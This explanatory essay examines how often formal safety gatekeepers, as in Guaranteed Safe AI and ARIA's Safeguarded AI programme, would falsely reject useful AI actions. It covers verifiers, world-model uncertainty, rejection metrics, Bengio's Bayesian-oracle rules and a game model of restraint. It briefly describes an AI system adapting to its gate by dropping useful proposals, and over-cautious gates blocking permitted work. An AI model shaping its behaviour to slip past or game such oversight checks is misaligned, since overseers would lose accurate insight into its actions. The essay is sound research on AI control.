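# How often would formal gatekeepers reject the useful actions of general-purpose AI?

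## What is a formal gatekeeper, and when does it reject an action?

A formal gatekeeper is a component that checks an AI system's actions before they take effect. It lets an action through only if a computer procedure can verify, against a mathematical model of the world, that the action meets a stated safety requirement. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants already work to a similar standard. They must give positive evidence that a design is safe, and a run of tests without an accident is not enough. Developers of AI systems mostly rely on tests, which can reveal faults but cannot cover every situation a deployed system will encounter.

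*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave several research agendas of this kind a common name and architecture. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) then funded a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to put the architecture into practice. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), used the word "gatekeeper" for the safeguard that would keep an autonomous AI agent within agreed limits. ARIA has since changed the programme's course (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025).

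### World model, safety specification and verifier

The architecture has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI system took a given action. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define it as a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because some uncertainty can't be given a precise probability. For example, a grid engineer may have good statistics on evening demand but no basis for estimating the probability that a neighbouring operator will change its rules. The second kind of uncertainty, which requires considering a range of probabilities, is called Knightian uncertainty.

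The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It is often an upper limit on the probability of harm, called the harm threshold. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the thesis for ARIA's programme, gives the example of a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

The verifier checks the action against the specification, relative to the world model. The strongest verifiers use a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a small, simple program can check. Finding the proof may take a powerful AI system that nobody trusts, but people need to trust only the program that checks it. Weaker verifiers give an estimate that improves with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough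 for people to read). They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where the verifier's error has at least a known limit.

The verifier's results hold only relative to the other two parts. If the model omits a way an action can do damage, even a correct proof will not reveal it.

### One change to a power-grid schedule

Dalrymple's thesis lists real-time power dispatch among its applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a project to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries with learned controllers, which system operators have so far not adopted because such controllers lack safety guarantees. Power dispatch is also a favorable example for Guaranteed Safe AI, since Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names electrical grids as a good fit for the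 approach and chatbots as a poor one.

Suppose that at 16:30 an AI system proposes to hold a gas plant at low output from 17:00 to 18:00 and meet the evening peak by discharging several thousand home batteries. The world model takes the present state of the grid and the proposed schedule, and returns a range of possible values for peak demand, the number of batteries that respond, and the current in each line. The specification requires the chance of an overloaded line during that hour to stay below 1 in 10,000. The verifier searches for a proof that the schedule meets this limit even in the worst case the model allows. If it finds one, the schedule goes to the grid.

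If it finds none, the gatekeeper refuses the schedule and a fallback takes over. The fallback varies widely between designs. Dalrymple's thesis proposes a proof checker that returns a counterexample or an informative error message, which the AI system can use to revise its proposal. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026), a trusted component supplies a repaired action, and the verifier checks the repair before anything runs. The control loop in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) substitutes a safe action for one that definitely breaks a constraint, and sends uncertain cases to a human for approval. Other designs hand control to a simpler backup controller.

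Doing nothing is a fallback only where doing nothing is safe. The grid has to meet demand at 17:00 whatever the gatekeeper decides. Dalrymple and colleagues argue for a trustworthy backup with the similar example of a moving car, which needs a controller. In the grid example, the old schedule stays in force after a refusal and the gas plant runs as usual. Electricity is then more expensive for an hour, which may matter a little or a lot depending on how often it happens.

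### Checking each action or certifying the policy

The gatekeeper in this example checks each action at run time, when the AI system proposes it. A verifier could instead certify a whole policy, the AI system's complete rule for choosing actions, before deployment. It would then have to prove that the policy meets the specification in every situation the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues count both approaches as guaranteed safe AI, though their formal definition is written for policies.

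Dalrymple notes that run-time checking is attractive where proving all possible cases would take exponential computation, but it requires a verifier fast enough to keep up with events. Certifying a policy in advance removes that time pressure, and a certified policy doesn't need a gate to refuse individual actions. But certification can still prevent useful actions, in ways that a log of rejections wouldn't show. If certification fails, operators lose the whole policy, including the safe actions it would have taken. If developers retrain the policy until it passes, it may end up avoiding useful actions because they are hard to prove safe.

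Many proposals combine work done in advance with checks at run time. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves in advance that the software around an AI agent enforces a safety property for every action the agent could emit, without assuming anything about the agent. The proof certifies the gate, which can still block individual actions in use. The method works only for properties that engineers can state in terms of the action's type and the system's state, without referring to the meaning of the agent's words. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a two-stage system, VeriGuard, that settles the permitted policy offline and then checks each action against it. Ammann's 2026 thesis envisages a certificate that covers a main controller, run-time monitor and backup controller together. In all three designs, a component still decides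 on individual actions at run time, so a rejection rate is still meaningful.

### Why a safety gate refuses some safe actions

A verifier is sound if it never passes an action that violates the specification in the model. It is complete if it passes every action that satisfies the specification in the model. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that passes everything is complete and one that refuses everything is sound. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking the actions of language-model agents before they run, calls a verifier that refuses everything "trivially safe but useless".

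*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run on a computer. The paper proves that no algorithm can block all the dangerous programs and only those, for any non-trivial set of dangerous programs of the kind it studies. Such an algorithm could decide whether any given program is dangerous, which an earlier result in the paper shows is impossible.

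This theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so it doesn't apply to a grid model with finitely many states and a one-hour horizon. The obstacle there is the amount of computation required. The theorem also doesn't determine how often a guardrail would wrongly block harmless programs, since it is consistent with a guardrail that blocks one in a billion of them and with one that blocks half.

A designer who has to give up one of the two properties will normally give up completeness, because a false acceptance (an unacceptable action that gets through) may black out a city, while a false rejection (an acceptable action that the gate refuses) wastes an opportunity. This choice depends on which error does more harm, so it could be different where refusals are themselves dangerous.

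The world model involves a similar sacrifice. No model of a grid, let alone of a society, will predict exactly what happens, so advocates of gatekeepers aim for an over-approximation, which is a model that allows every outcome that can occur and some that cannot. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann gives the example of a model that puts a system's temperature below 50 degrees. That claim is accurate whether the temperature is 20 or 49, though it doesn't specify which.

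Whether this looseness matters depends on the limit in the specification. If the limit is 60 degrees, a prediction of "below 50" is enough to show that the action meets it. If the limit is 45 and the true temperature would be 41, the action is safe and the model's prediction is correct, but the verifier cannot approve the action because the model does not rule out 48.

Ammann argues that we could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body. We would only need to check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. She concedes that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, which presumably have to enter cells to work. Specifications can be conservative in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for safety.

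These layers of caution add up. In a well-built gatekeeper with a limit on the probability of harm, four quantities stand in a fixed order:

true probability of harm ≤ probability of what the specification counts as harm ≤ highest such probability the model allows ≤ upper bound the verifier can prove

The gatekeeper compares only the last quantity, the bound that the verifier can prove, with the harm threshold. If the bound is low enough, so are the other quantities, but the bound can exceed the threshold even when the true risk is well below it. In the grid schedule example, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true risk of harm is 1 in 100,000. The specification also counts brief overloads that damage nothing, which raises the figure to 1 in 50,000. The model allows for an unusually cold evening, which raises it to 1 in 20,000. The best bound that the verifier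 can prove before 17:00 is 1 in 5,000, so the gatekeeper rejects the schedule even though its true risk is a tenth of the threshold. The quantities may not rise in this order if the specification omits a real harm or the model omits a real outcome, and a dangerous action may then pass.

### Four grounds for rejection

A plain "no" from the gatekeeper can have four different grounds, all of which could arise with the battery schedule:

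- The verifier shows the action to be unsafe. Even on the most favourable assumptions that the model allows, the batteries cannot cover the peak and the risk of an overload exceeds the threshold.
- The model is too uncertain to tell. The risk is acceptable if most households leave their batteries connected and unacceptable if many do not, and the model contains no data that would narrow the range.
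- The specification does not cover the action. The rules deal with power plants and transmission lines and have no entry for home batteries. Under default deny, the rule that whatever the specification does not expressly allow is refused, the schedule fails without any finding about its risk.
- The verifier finds no proof in time. The schedule may satisfy the specification throughout the model, but 17:00 arrives first. Ammann's 2026 thesis acknowledges that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable at all.

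A refusal is certain to be correct within the model only if the gatekeeper has proved the action unsafe. Even then, the refusal can be wrong in practice because the model is inaccurate. If the specification uses an outdated rating for a line that engineers have since reinforced, the gatekeeper can reject a good schedule even though its proof is correct.

In practice, the grounds for rejection are easy to confuse. A counterexample in an over-approximate model may describe an outcome that cannot occur, in which case the rejection results from the model's uncertainty rather than a demonstrated danger. Some gates also let an action run when evidence is missing. The guard in *Look Before You Leap* can abstain on a valid shell command that a naive check would reject, which lets the command run. This avoids a false rejection but also allows some actions that nobody has verified. A strict formal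 gatekeeper cannot do this, because it refuses any action that lacks a proof.

How often would such a gatekeeper reject the useful actions of a general-purpose AI system because the model is too uncertain, the specification has a gap, or the proof does not arrive in time? The grid is a relatively easy case on all three counts because its physics is well understood, its operators have been writing rules for decades, and an hour is a short horizon. An AI system that negotiates contracts, runs experiments or advises strangers has none of these advantages, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect specifications to become harder to write as settings become more open-ended. No study appears to have measured how often a complete gatekeeper rejects such actions. The available evidence consists of a few theorems, measurements on narrower systems such as safety filters for robots and rule-based gates for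 language-model agents, and much argument about how far these results apply to general-purpose AI.

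## How is a rejection rate measured, and what rate is tolerable?

The raw rejection rate is the number of proposals a gatekeeper refuses divided by the number it receives. Coverage is the share it lets through. These are the easiest figures to obtain, because an operator can calculate them from a log without knowing anything about the actions.

The false rejection rate is the share of acceptable proposals that the gatekeeper refuses. It takes more work to measure because somebody has to decide which proposals were acceptable. A value-weighted version divides the total value of the acceptable actions refused by the total value of all the acceptable actions proposed. The three gates below, with invented numbers, show how much these figures can differ.

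| Gate | 1,000 proposals received | Refused | Raw rejection rate | Coverage | False rejection rate | Value-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 unacceptable, 100 acceptable | the 900 unacceptable | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 900 unacceptable, 100 acceptable | all 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| C | all acceptable: 990 worth £1 each, 10 worth £99 each | the 10 worth £99 | 1% | 99% | 1% | 50% |

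Gates A and B have similar raw rejection rates, but B blocks every useful action while A blocks none. Gate C's log looks best of the three, but the gate loses half the available value.

A formal gatekeeper may well behave like gate C. Unusual actions are more likely to fall outside the model's data or the specification's rules, and some of the most valuable proposals from a general-purpose AI system will be unusual. This is a guess, and checking it would require a value-weighted measurement.

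### Judging actions that never ran

A refused action never happens, so an evaluator has to infer what it would have done. One way is to replay recorded behaviour. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a compiler that turns a written policy into a gate on a language-model agent's tool calls, which are requests for software to do something such as cancel a booking. They ran the gate's rules over calls that an ungated agent had made in simulated airline customer service, and compared the refusals with those of a separate, hand-written rule set. The hand-written rules also refused all 228 calls that the gate's rules refused.

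This figure is the precision of the refusals, the share of them that an independent judgment endorses. It depends heavily on how the judge reads the policy's requirement that the customer confirm a change before the agent makes it. If every change needs its own confirmation, 66.3% of the agent's 353 state-changing calls broke the policy. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, 36.8% did, or 130 calls, so at least 98 of the 228 refusals would be false. The same gate's false rejection rate would rise from zero to roughly 44% of the acceptable state-changing calls.

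Counts of single actions also don't show whether the agent finished the task. Safe completion, the share of tasks finished without violating the specification, measures both safety and completion. *Ghost in the Context* (2026), a study of how agents lose track of their instructions, counts a task as safely completed only if the agent proposes the expected safe action and nothing unsafe. A gate can't score well by blocking everything, because unnecessary refusals don't count as safe completions, and inaction counts only when the right response was to do nothing or escalate.

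Safety rates also depend on the denominator. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports unsafe actions per task, not per executed action. If a gate allows only one action across 100 tasks and that action is unsafe, its risk is 1% per task but 100% per executed action. The paper reports coverage next to risk, which helps show when a gate has a low per-task risk because it allows few actions. It includes a policy that hands practically every proposal to a person, which carries out no unsafe actions and completes no tasks automatically.

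### The rate depends on the proposer

Each of these rates depends on the AI system as well as the gate. Gates A and C in the table might be the same gate, connected to a careless AI system in one case and a careful one in the other.

An AI system can also adapt to its gate. If it revises its proposals until the proof checker accepts them, as planned in Dalrymple's thesis, the logged rejection rate will be close to zero. Some of that improvement is real, because the system has found a provable way to do the same job. The rest could come from useful actions the system no longer proposes, as with a policy retrained until it passes certification. In the grid example, the system might learn to leave the gas plant running every evening and never propose using the batteries.

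To measure this loss, an evaluator would have to compare what the gated system achieves with an outside reference, such as the same AI system working on the same tasks in simulation without a gate, because the loss would not show up in any rate computed from proposals. Ideally the reference would leave out any gains the ungated system makes by breaking the specification.

### How small rates compound over a task

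Agents rarely finish a task in one action. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, every step is necessary, and the gate falsely rejects 2% of acceptable steps. If the rejections are independent and there is no fallback, the agent finishes with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. At the same rejection rate, it fails more often than not on tasks longer than 34 steps. For the agent to finish 90% of 50-step tasks, the false rejection rate would have to be at most about 0.2%, and for 500-step tasks, at most about 0.02%.

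Independence is a strong assumption, and the 36% completion rate depends heavily on it. At the same per-action refusal rate of 2%, 98% of tasks finish if all the refusals fall in the other 2%, and none finish if every task contains exactly one refusal. A formal gatekeeper's refusals will probably cluster, because a gap in the specification affects every step of the same kind. Tasks that the specification covers well should therefore finish more than 36% of the time, and tasks that touch a gap should finish less often.

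A fallback also helps. If the gatekeeper accepts a revised proposal for nine in ten refused steps, the effective rejection rate drops from 2% to 0.2%, and about 90% of the 50-step tasks finish. For long tasks, the rate of safe completion with the fallback in place is therefore much more informative than any per-action rate.

### A break-even rule

How high a false rejection rate is worth putting up with? A simple expected-value calculation gives a first answer. Suppose that a share *h* of an AI system's proposals is harmful, each causing a loss *L* if it goes ahead, and a share *u* is useful, each worth *v*. Any other proposals neither help nor hurt. The gate misses a share *m* of the harmful proposals and refuses a share *f* of the useful ones. The average worth of a proposal is

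without the gate: *uv* − *hL*

with the gate: (1 − *f*)*uv* − *mhL*

The gate pays if it raises this average, which it does as long as

*f* < *h*(1 − *m*)*L* / (*uv*)

The right-hand side is the harm the gate prevents divided by the value of the useful actions it could reject. Suppose one in 1,000 of a system's proposals is harmful (*h* = 0.1%), nearly all the others are useful, and the gate misses no harmful proposals (*m* = 0). If a harmful action does 100 times as much harm as a useful one does good, the gate is worth using up to a false rejection rate of about 10%. If the ratio is only 10 to 1, the limit is about 1%. A gate that misses a fifth of the harmful proposals prevents a fifth less harm, so its limits are 8% and 0.8%.

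Operators might well switch off a gate that breaks even, because most of its refusals can still be mistakes. In 100,000 proposals, the gate with the 10% limit would stop 100 harmful actions and refuse about 10,000 useful ones, so about 99 of every 100 refusals would be mistakes. The refusals in *NOMOS* were so precise partly because the ungated agent broke the rules so often.

The share of harmful proposals matters just as much when applying benchmark results to real use. Zheng and colleagues tested a small language model as a verifier that rejected 63% of safe proposals and approved 25% of unsafe ones. In their benchmark, which deliberately injects faults, about 44% of proposals are unsafe. If every safe proposal counts as useful, even this poor verifier is better there than approving everything, provided a harmful action does slightly more harm than a useful one does good. If only one proposal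 in 1,000 were harmful, a harmful action would have to do more than 800 times as much harm as a useful one does good.

The rule compares a gated system with the same system ungated, which is the wrong comparison when harms are severe. If *h* = 0.1% and losses exceed about 1,000*v*, the ungated system does more harm than good, so even a gate that refuses everything would satisfy the rule. The realistic alternative is then to use no AI system, and the gated system is better than that as long as (1 − *f*)*uv* exceeds *mhL*. At the same *h*, if the loss from a harmful action is 10,000 times the value of a useful one and the gate misses 5% of harmful actions, the false rejection rate must stay below about 50%. If the gate misses none, the system yields a gain at any false rejection rate below 100%, before the cost of running the gate.

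Dalrymple sets this kind of standard for his programme's demonstrations, which are meant to improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations. If a grid operator keeps the old schedule whenever the gatekeeper rejects a new one, the operator still gains from every better schedule that passes.

### What the break-even rule leaves out

The rule treats every useful action as equally valuable. For a gate like C, an analyst should replace *f* with the value-weighted rate, which raises the estimated loss from 1% to 50%. The rule also assumes that each refusal loses exactly *v*. The true loss is smaller if a retry or a human reviewer recovers the action, and larger if the refusal makes a 50-step task fail or is itself dangerous.

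The rule also omits the proposer's reaction to a refusal. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a study of simple rule-based gates for agents, notes that a monitor can be worth having even if it lowers task success, which is the case the rule describes, but it also reports a case where blocking actions raised both safety and task success. Yu and colleagues found higher task success on their airline tasks too. They attribute this to the benchmark's scoring, which already fails a task if the agent makes a forbidden change to the database, so blocking the change gives the agent a chance to replan. In such settings, a correct refusal is worth more than the harm it avoids.

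Nobody knows *h* or *L* for rare and severe harms, and this Knightian uncertainty makes the tolerable false rejection rate uncertain too. If the share of harmful proposals could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, and a harmful action does 100 times as much harm as a useful one does good, the tolerable rate could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. An average is also a poor guide to irreversible harms, because most people would accept more refusals than the rule allows in order to prevent them.

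Finally, the company that runs the gate may not bear the whole loss when its system does damage. If it would pay for only a tenth of that damage, and the gate is worth having for society at a false rejection rate of up to 10%, then the gate is worth having for the company only up to 1%. Competition adds to the pressure against using a gate, because a rival without one keeps all the useful actions.

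### ARIA's 5% target and the game behind it

Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA addresses this competitive problem for the technology as a whole. It sets a target for safeguarded AI to deliver more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value. This limited use would have to last less than 15 years, by which time AI systems with safety guarantees would have made the world resilient enough to release the full potential of superhuman AI. If rejections caused the whole shortfall, the target would tolerate a value-weighted rejection rate of almost 95%. In practice, some of the shortfall would come from applications that nobody tries to certify.

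The target rests on a game between two players, each of whom chooses safe design or mainstream AI. Dalrymple assumes that mainstream AI ends in an accident worth nothing to anyone with probability 50%, and safe design with probability 0.6%. A player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins the race only 5% of the time. The loser of a race to mainstream AI keeps 10% of the winner's value if there is no accident. The share α of mainstream value that safe design retains over the long run is

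α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

where α₀ is the share it retains during the restricted period, T is the length of that period in years, and γ discounts each later year. Dalrymple discounts at 5.33% a year, the US federal funds rate when he wrote. After year T the players receive the full value.

His worked example uses a ten-year restriction and α₀ = 16.9%, which makes α about 66%. If both players choose safe design, each has an expected payoff of 0.66, where 1 is the value of winning with mainstream AI and no accident. A player who switches to mainstream AI alone gets 0.51. If both choose mainstream AI, each expects 0.28, and a player who switches to safe design alone gets 0.08. Mutual restraint and an unrestrained race are therefore both stable, which makes the game a Stag Hunt.

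Under these assumptions, mutual restraint is stable if α is above about 0.505. If α is below about 0.278, the game is a Deadlock, in which both players prefer the race. Between those values it is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both would be better off with restraint but each gains by defecting.

The thesis's accessible version describes its chart of these regions inconsistently. It gives the Stag Hunt region as 14 years or less and 50% of value or more, but places two points inside it at 13 years with 6% and 10 years with 20%. The formula in Appendix B also puts both points in the region, with α at about 0.54 and 0.68. The appendix gives 16.9% instead of 20% for the ten-year point, which doesn't change its region. The 14-year and 50% limits are probably where the region's boundary meets the two axes. With no interim value, restraint is stable for restrictions of up to about 13 years. If the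 restriction never ends, safe design has to retain about half the value.

If safe design retains 5% of AI's value (α₀ = 5%), the restriction can last about 14 years, only one year longer than if it retains nothing. For a 15-year restriction, safe design would need to retain 8.6%. Such low retention is tolerable in the model mainly because the restriction is temporary. A permanent gatekeeper would be tolerable only if it lost no more than about half of AI's value.

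The result is also sensitive to the 50% accident probability, which Dalrymple chose as a "minimally confident" figure and did not estimate. If the probability is 10%, α has to exceed about 0.91. A system that retained 5% of the value could then be restricted for less than two years, and a permanent restriction could sacrifice no more than 9% of the value. A lower discount rate allows a longer restriction. At 1% a year, with the original accident probability, a system that retained 5% of the value could be restricted for about 74 years.

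ARIA changed course in November 2025 because frontier AI was advancing faster than Dalrymple had expected. Ammann's 2026 thesis includes neither the 5% target nor the game, and Ammann writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. Such doubts matter in a Stag Hunt, where each player's best choice depends on what the other will do. At 13 years and 6%, a player would need to be about 87% sure of the other's restraint before choosing safe design. The figure is about 57% in Dalrymple's ten-year example, and it would still be about 28% if the gatekeeper caused no loss at all.

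## How does uncertainty in the world model raise the rejection rate?

The designers of a gatekeeper will rarely have one world model they can rely on, because several theories usually fit the data. These theories may give different estimates of the harm an action would cause. The gatekeeper could average the estimates, giving more weight to the more plausible theories, or it could use the highest estimate from any plausible theory. Using the highest estimate allows a stronger guarantee, but it can also cause many more false rejections, especially when there are many theories.

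### Averaging the theories or using the worst one

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the choice with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the evidence, and one theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions of harm, the majority can outvote the one member who correctly predicts a disaster. If it always adopts the highest prediction, the true probability of harm cannot exceed the committee's figure.

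Some theories are much more plausible than others, and a rule that took account of all of them would have to include absurd ones. Bengio and colleagues therefore use each theory's posterior, which is its probability given the data. The posterior is proportional to the theory's prior (its probability before any data) multiplied by the probability the theory assigned to the observed data.

Their main rule ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps the theory in place *n* if

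P(*n*) ≥ α × [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(*n*)]

where P is the posterior and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. In words, a theory stays if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the likelier theories. The gate then takes the highest harm estimate among the theories it has kept, and rejects the action if that estimate exceeds the harm threshold.

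Suppose an AI system wants to discharge home batteries one evening, and the grid operator has three theories about that evening. The harm threshold is 1%, and the numbers are invented.

| Theory | Posterior | Estimated harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households behave as usual | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| A cold spell raises demand | 0.08 | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| A faulty update disconnects many batteries | 0.02 | 30% | 0.60% |

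The average harm is the sum of the last column, 0.73%, so an averaging gate passes the schedule. With α = 0.05, the cold-spell theory stays because its posterior is at least 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049. The gate drops the faulty-update theory because its posterior is 0.02, below the required 0.05. The highest remaining estimate of harm is 0.5%, so the schedule passes. With α = 0.01, the threshold for the faulty-update theory falls to 0.01, so that theory stays. The highest estimate is then 30%, and the gate rejects the schedule.

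If the posteriors are accurate, this refusal has a 98% chance of being a false rejection, because only the faulty-update theory puts the risk above the threshold. In the other 2% of cases, the gate stops an action whose true risk is 30 times the threshold. An operator who fully trusted the posteriors and cared only about expected harm would use the average risk across the theories. The case for more caution is that the posteriors may be wrong. Bengio argues in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that with a superintelligent AI we can't risk, among other things, confidently wrong predictions of harm.

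The worst-theory gate isn't always stricter than the averaging gate. With α = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.6%, the worst-theory gate would pass the schedule and the averaging gate would reject it, because the average still includes the faulty update, which the worst-theory gate has discarded. A large α can therefore make the worst-theory gate ignore unlikely disasters completely.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule, which uses the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm. In the table, that is the faulty-update theory, so this gate rejects the schedule too. The rule's guarantee holds only after an unspecified amount of data, and it assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An agent whose choices affect what it sees next will generally violate that assumption.

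### Why more theories mean more refusals

The guarantee for the main rule depends on the prior of the true theory. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, the gate keeps the true theory at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest estimate is then never below the true probability of harm, however the data change over time.

Bengio and colleagues prove that 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory does not rise on average as data come in. They compare it to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to make money. If such a stock had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could buy it, sell if it rose that far, and profit on average. So the chance of a twentyfold rise is at most 5%, and so is the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below a twentieth of its prior. A gate with α below a twentieth of that prior therefore has at least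 a 95% chance of never discarding the true theory.

A larger set of theories leaves less prior probability for each. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the true one has a prior of about 0.001, so a guarantee that holds with probability 95% (δ = 5%) requires α to be below about 0.00005.

A gate this cautious discards very few theories. One theory could have 90% of the posterior while the other 1,023 share the remaining 10% equally. Each of those would have a posterior of about 0.0001, twice the minimum for the gate to keep it, so any one of them could block the action. The leading theory would need about 95% of the posterior before the gate discarded the others.

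Suppose each theory wrongly puts the risk above the threshold for one safe action in 1,000, and these errors are independent. A gate that keeps ten theories would then reject about 1% of safe actions, one that keeps 100 about 10%, and one that keeps all 1,024 about 64%. Theories that share most of their assumptions would produce many of the same false alarms, so the real rejection rate should rise more slowly as theories are added.

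Data can remove false theories. If all 1,024 start out equally likely, a false one drops out once the data favour the truth over it by about 20,000 to 1. Doubling the number of theories doubles this ratio but requires little more data, because evidence multiplies. If each observation favours the truth by 2 to 1, the gate needs about 14 observations to reach 20,000 to 1 and one more to reach 40,000 to 1.

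This only works for theories that make different predictions about the data. An alarmist theory might make the same predictions as the true theory about everything observed so far and differ only on the action that the AI system now proposes. One critic of Bengio's approach gives the example of a theory that predicts harm whenever people don't understand what is going on. Years of data on well-understood actions would not count against this theory, and it would lead the gatekeeper to reject the unusual proposals that make a general-purpose AI system valuable.

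Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories might classify harmless actions as harmful and still be consistent with an arbitrarily large dataset. They list limiting this overcaution as their first open problem and suggest demonstrations by a mentor as one possible remedy.

Simple theories are especially troublesome if the designer favours simplicity, as many theorists of induction recommend. Suppose a theory's prior halves with each extra bit in its description. A true theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe then has a prior of about 10^−301, and α has to be smaller still. A short theory that overstates the danger starts with a far higher prior than the true theory, and it can keep blocking actions even when its posterior is minuscule.

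Keeping untested theories also helps make the gate safe. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether harm means what actually happens or what the sensors record. As long as the sensors work, the data favour neither. A gate with a small enough α keeps both, so it can refuse an action that would tamper with the sensors even though nobody has tampered with them before. But the gate can't distinguish a correct untested warning from an untested false alarm, so a designer who lowers α to keep the first also keeps the second.

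Bengio argues in his blog post on the paper that more computing power could make such gates safer, since estimates of the posterior can then converge to the true posterior. This would remove refusals caused by poor estimates, but not those caused by an alarmist theory that has enough weight in the true posterior.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a small artificial problem. In each episode, an agent chooses up to 25 times among ten options, called arms. The agent can see which of ten possible features each arm has. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the arm explodes and the episode ends.

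There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible hidden lists, each of which is a theory. The agent begins by treating them as equally likely and updates its beliefs after each reward. It picks arms at random but favours those it expects to pay well. Before each choice, a gate rules out the arms whose estimated chance of exploding exceeds the harm threshold. If it rules out all ten, the episode ends there. The experiment compares four gates over 10,000 episodes, at several thresholds:

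- a cheating gate that knows the hidden list and uses the true probability of an explosion;
- a gate that averages over the theories;
- a gate that uses the worst theory it has kept, at various values of α;
- a gate that uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm.

With α close to 0, the worst-theory gate rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. Raising the harm threshold made little difference, because the gate usually overestimated the danger. The gate based on the largest product was similarly conservative. With α close to 1, the worst-theory gate rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, this gate performed much like the averaging gate, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse.

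Even the cheating gate had many explosions at a threshold of 10%, because an agent that takes a 10% risk at each step has a 93% chance of an explosion within 25 steps. The threshold caused those explosions, not uncertainty about the hidden list.

At an α low enough for the 95% guarantee, a theory that is wrong about only one of the ten hidden digits would usually survive the whole episode. This helps to explain why a low α was so restrictive. Such a theory's predictions are off by 1 for arms with that feature and correct for the rest. A typical pull of an arm with the feature favours the truth by about 1.6 to 1, so it takes about 20 such pulls to reach 20,000 to 1. Only about half the arms have the feature, so 20 such pulls take roughly 40 steps if the agent chooses evenly, and the episode lasts at most 25. If the theory adds 1 to the average reward of an arm whose true chance of exploding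 is 1%, the estimated chance becomes about 9%.

A designer can reduce the refusals by raising α, but this weakens the protection against dangerous actions. In a separate test without a gate, in which the agent chose arms uniformly at random, Bengio and colleagues checked how often the rule's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger α, this happened considerably more often than the theorem guarantees, but the good overall figure came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. In this experiment, the theorem gives no guarantee once α exceeds 1/1,024, so the settings that allowed more reward lacked one unless the "middling" values were very small.

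The paper reports explosions and rewards but not the share of acceptable arms that each gate refused, so it provides no false rejection rate. The experiment also deliberately ties harm to high reward, to imitate cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An arm whose average reward equals the limit explodes half the time. To keep the risk at 1%, an arm's average has to be about 2.3 below the limit. Any good gate therefore has to refuse many of the highest-reward arms, so low reward alone doesn't show that a gate made mistakes. The difference in reward between the cheating gate and the others at the same threshold is a better measure of the reward lost to uncertainty, although explosions also affect it.

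The bandit is harder than many real settings because the agent has at most 25 observations and no fallback when the gate rejects every action. It is much easier in other ways, because the true theory is always among the 1,024, harm has an exact definition, and the agent can calculate the posterior. In a forum post introducing the paper, also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of its authors agreed that obtaining such a posterior for the real world is the hard part. Bengio hopes to get it from a "Scientist AI". In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he agreed that a core part of the idea is a system that gives the probability that a statement is true and takes no actions itself.

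### Ranges instead of single probabilities

The rules so far require a posterior probability for every theory. Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody has a good basis for assigning one, so the world model has to use ranges of probabilities.

An interval model gives each possible transition a lowest and a highest probability, such as 0.1% and 0.5% for a group of batteries failing to respond. A credal model is more general. It is a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, with no assumption about which is right. The world model of Dalrymple and colleagues is credal, and the gatekeeper uses the highest probability of harm under any distribution in the set.

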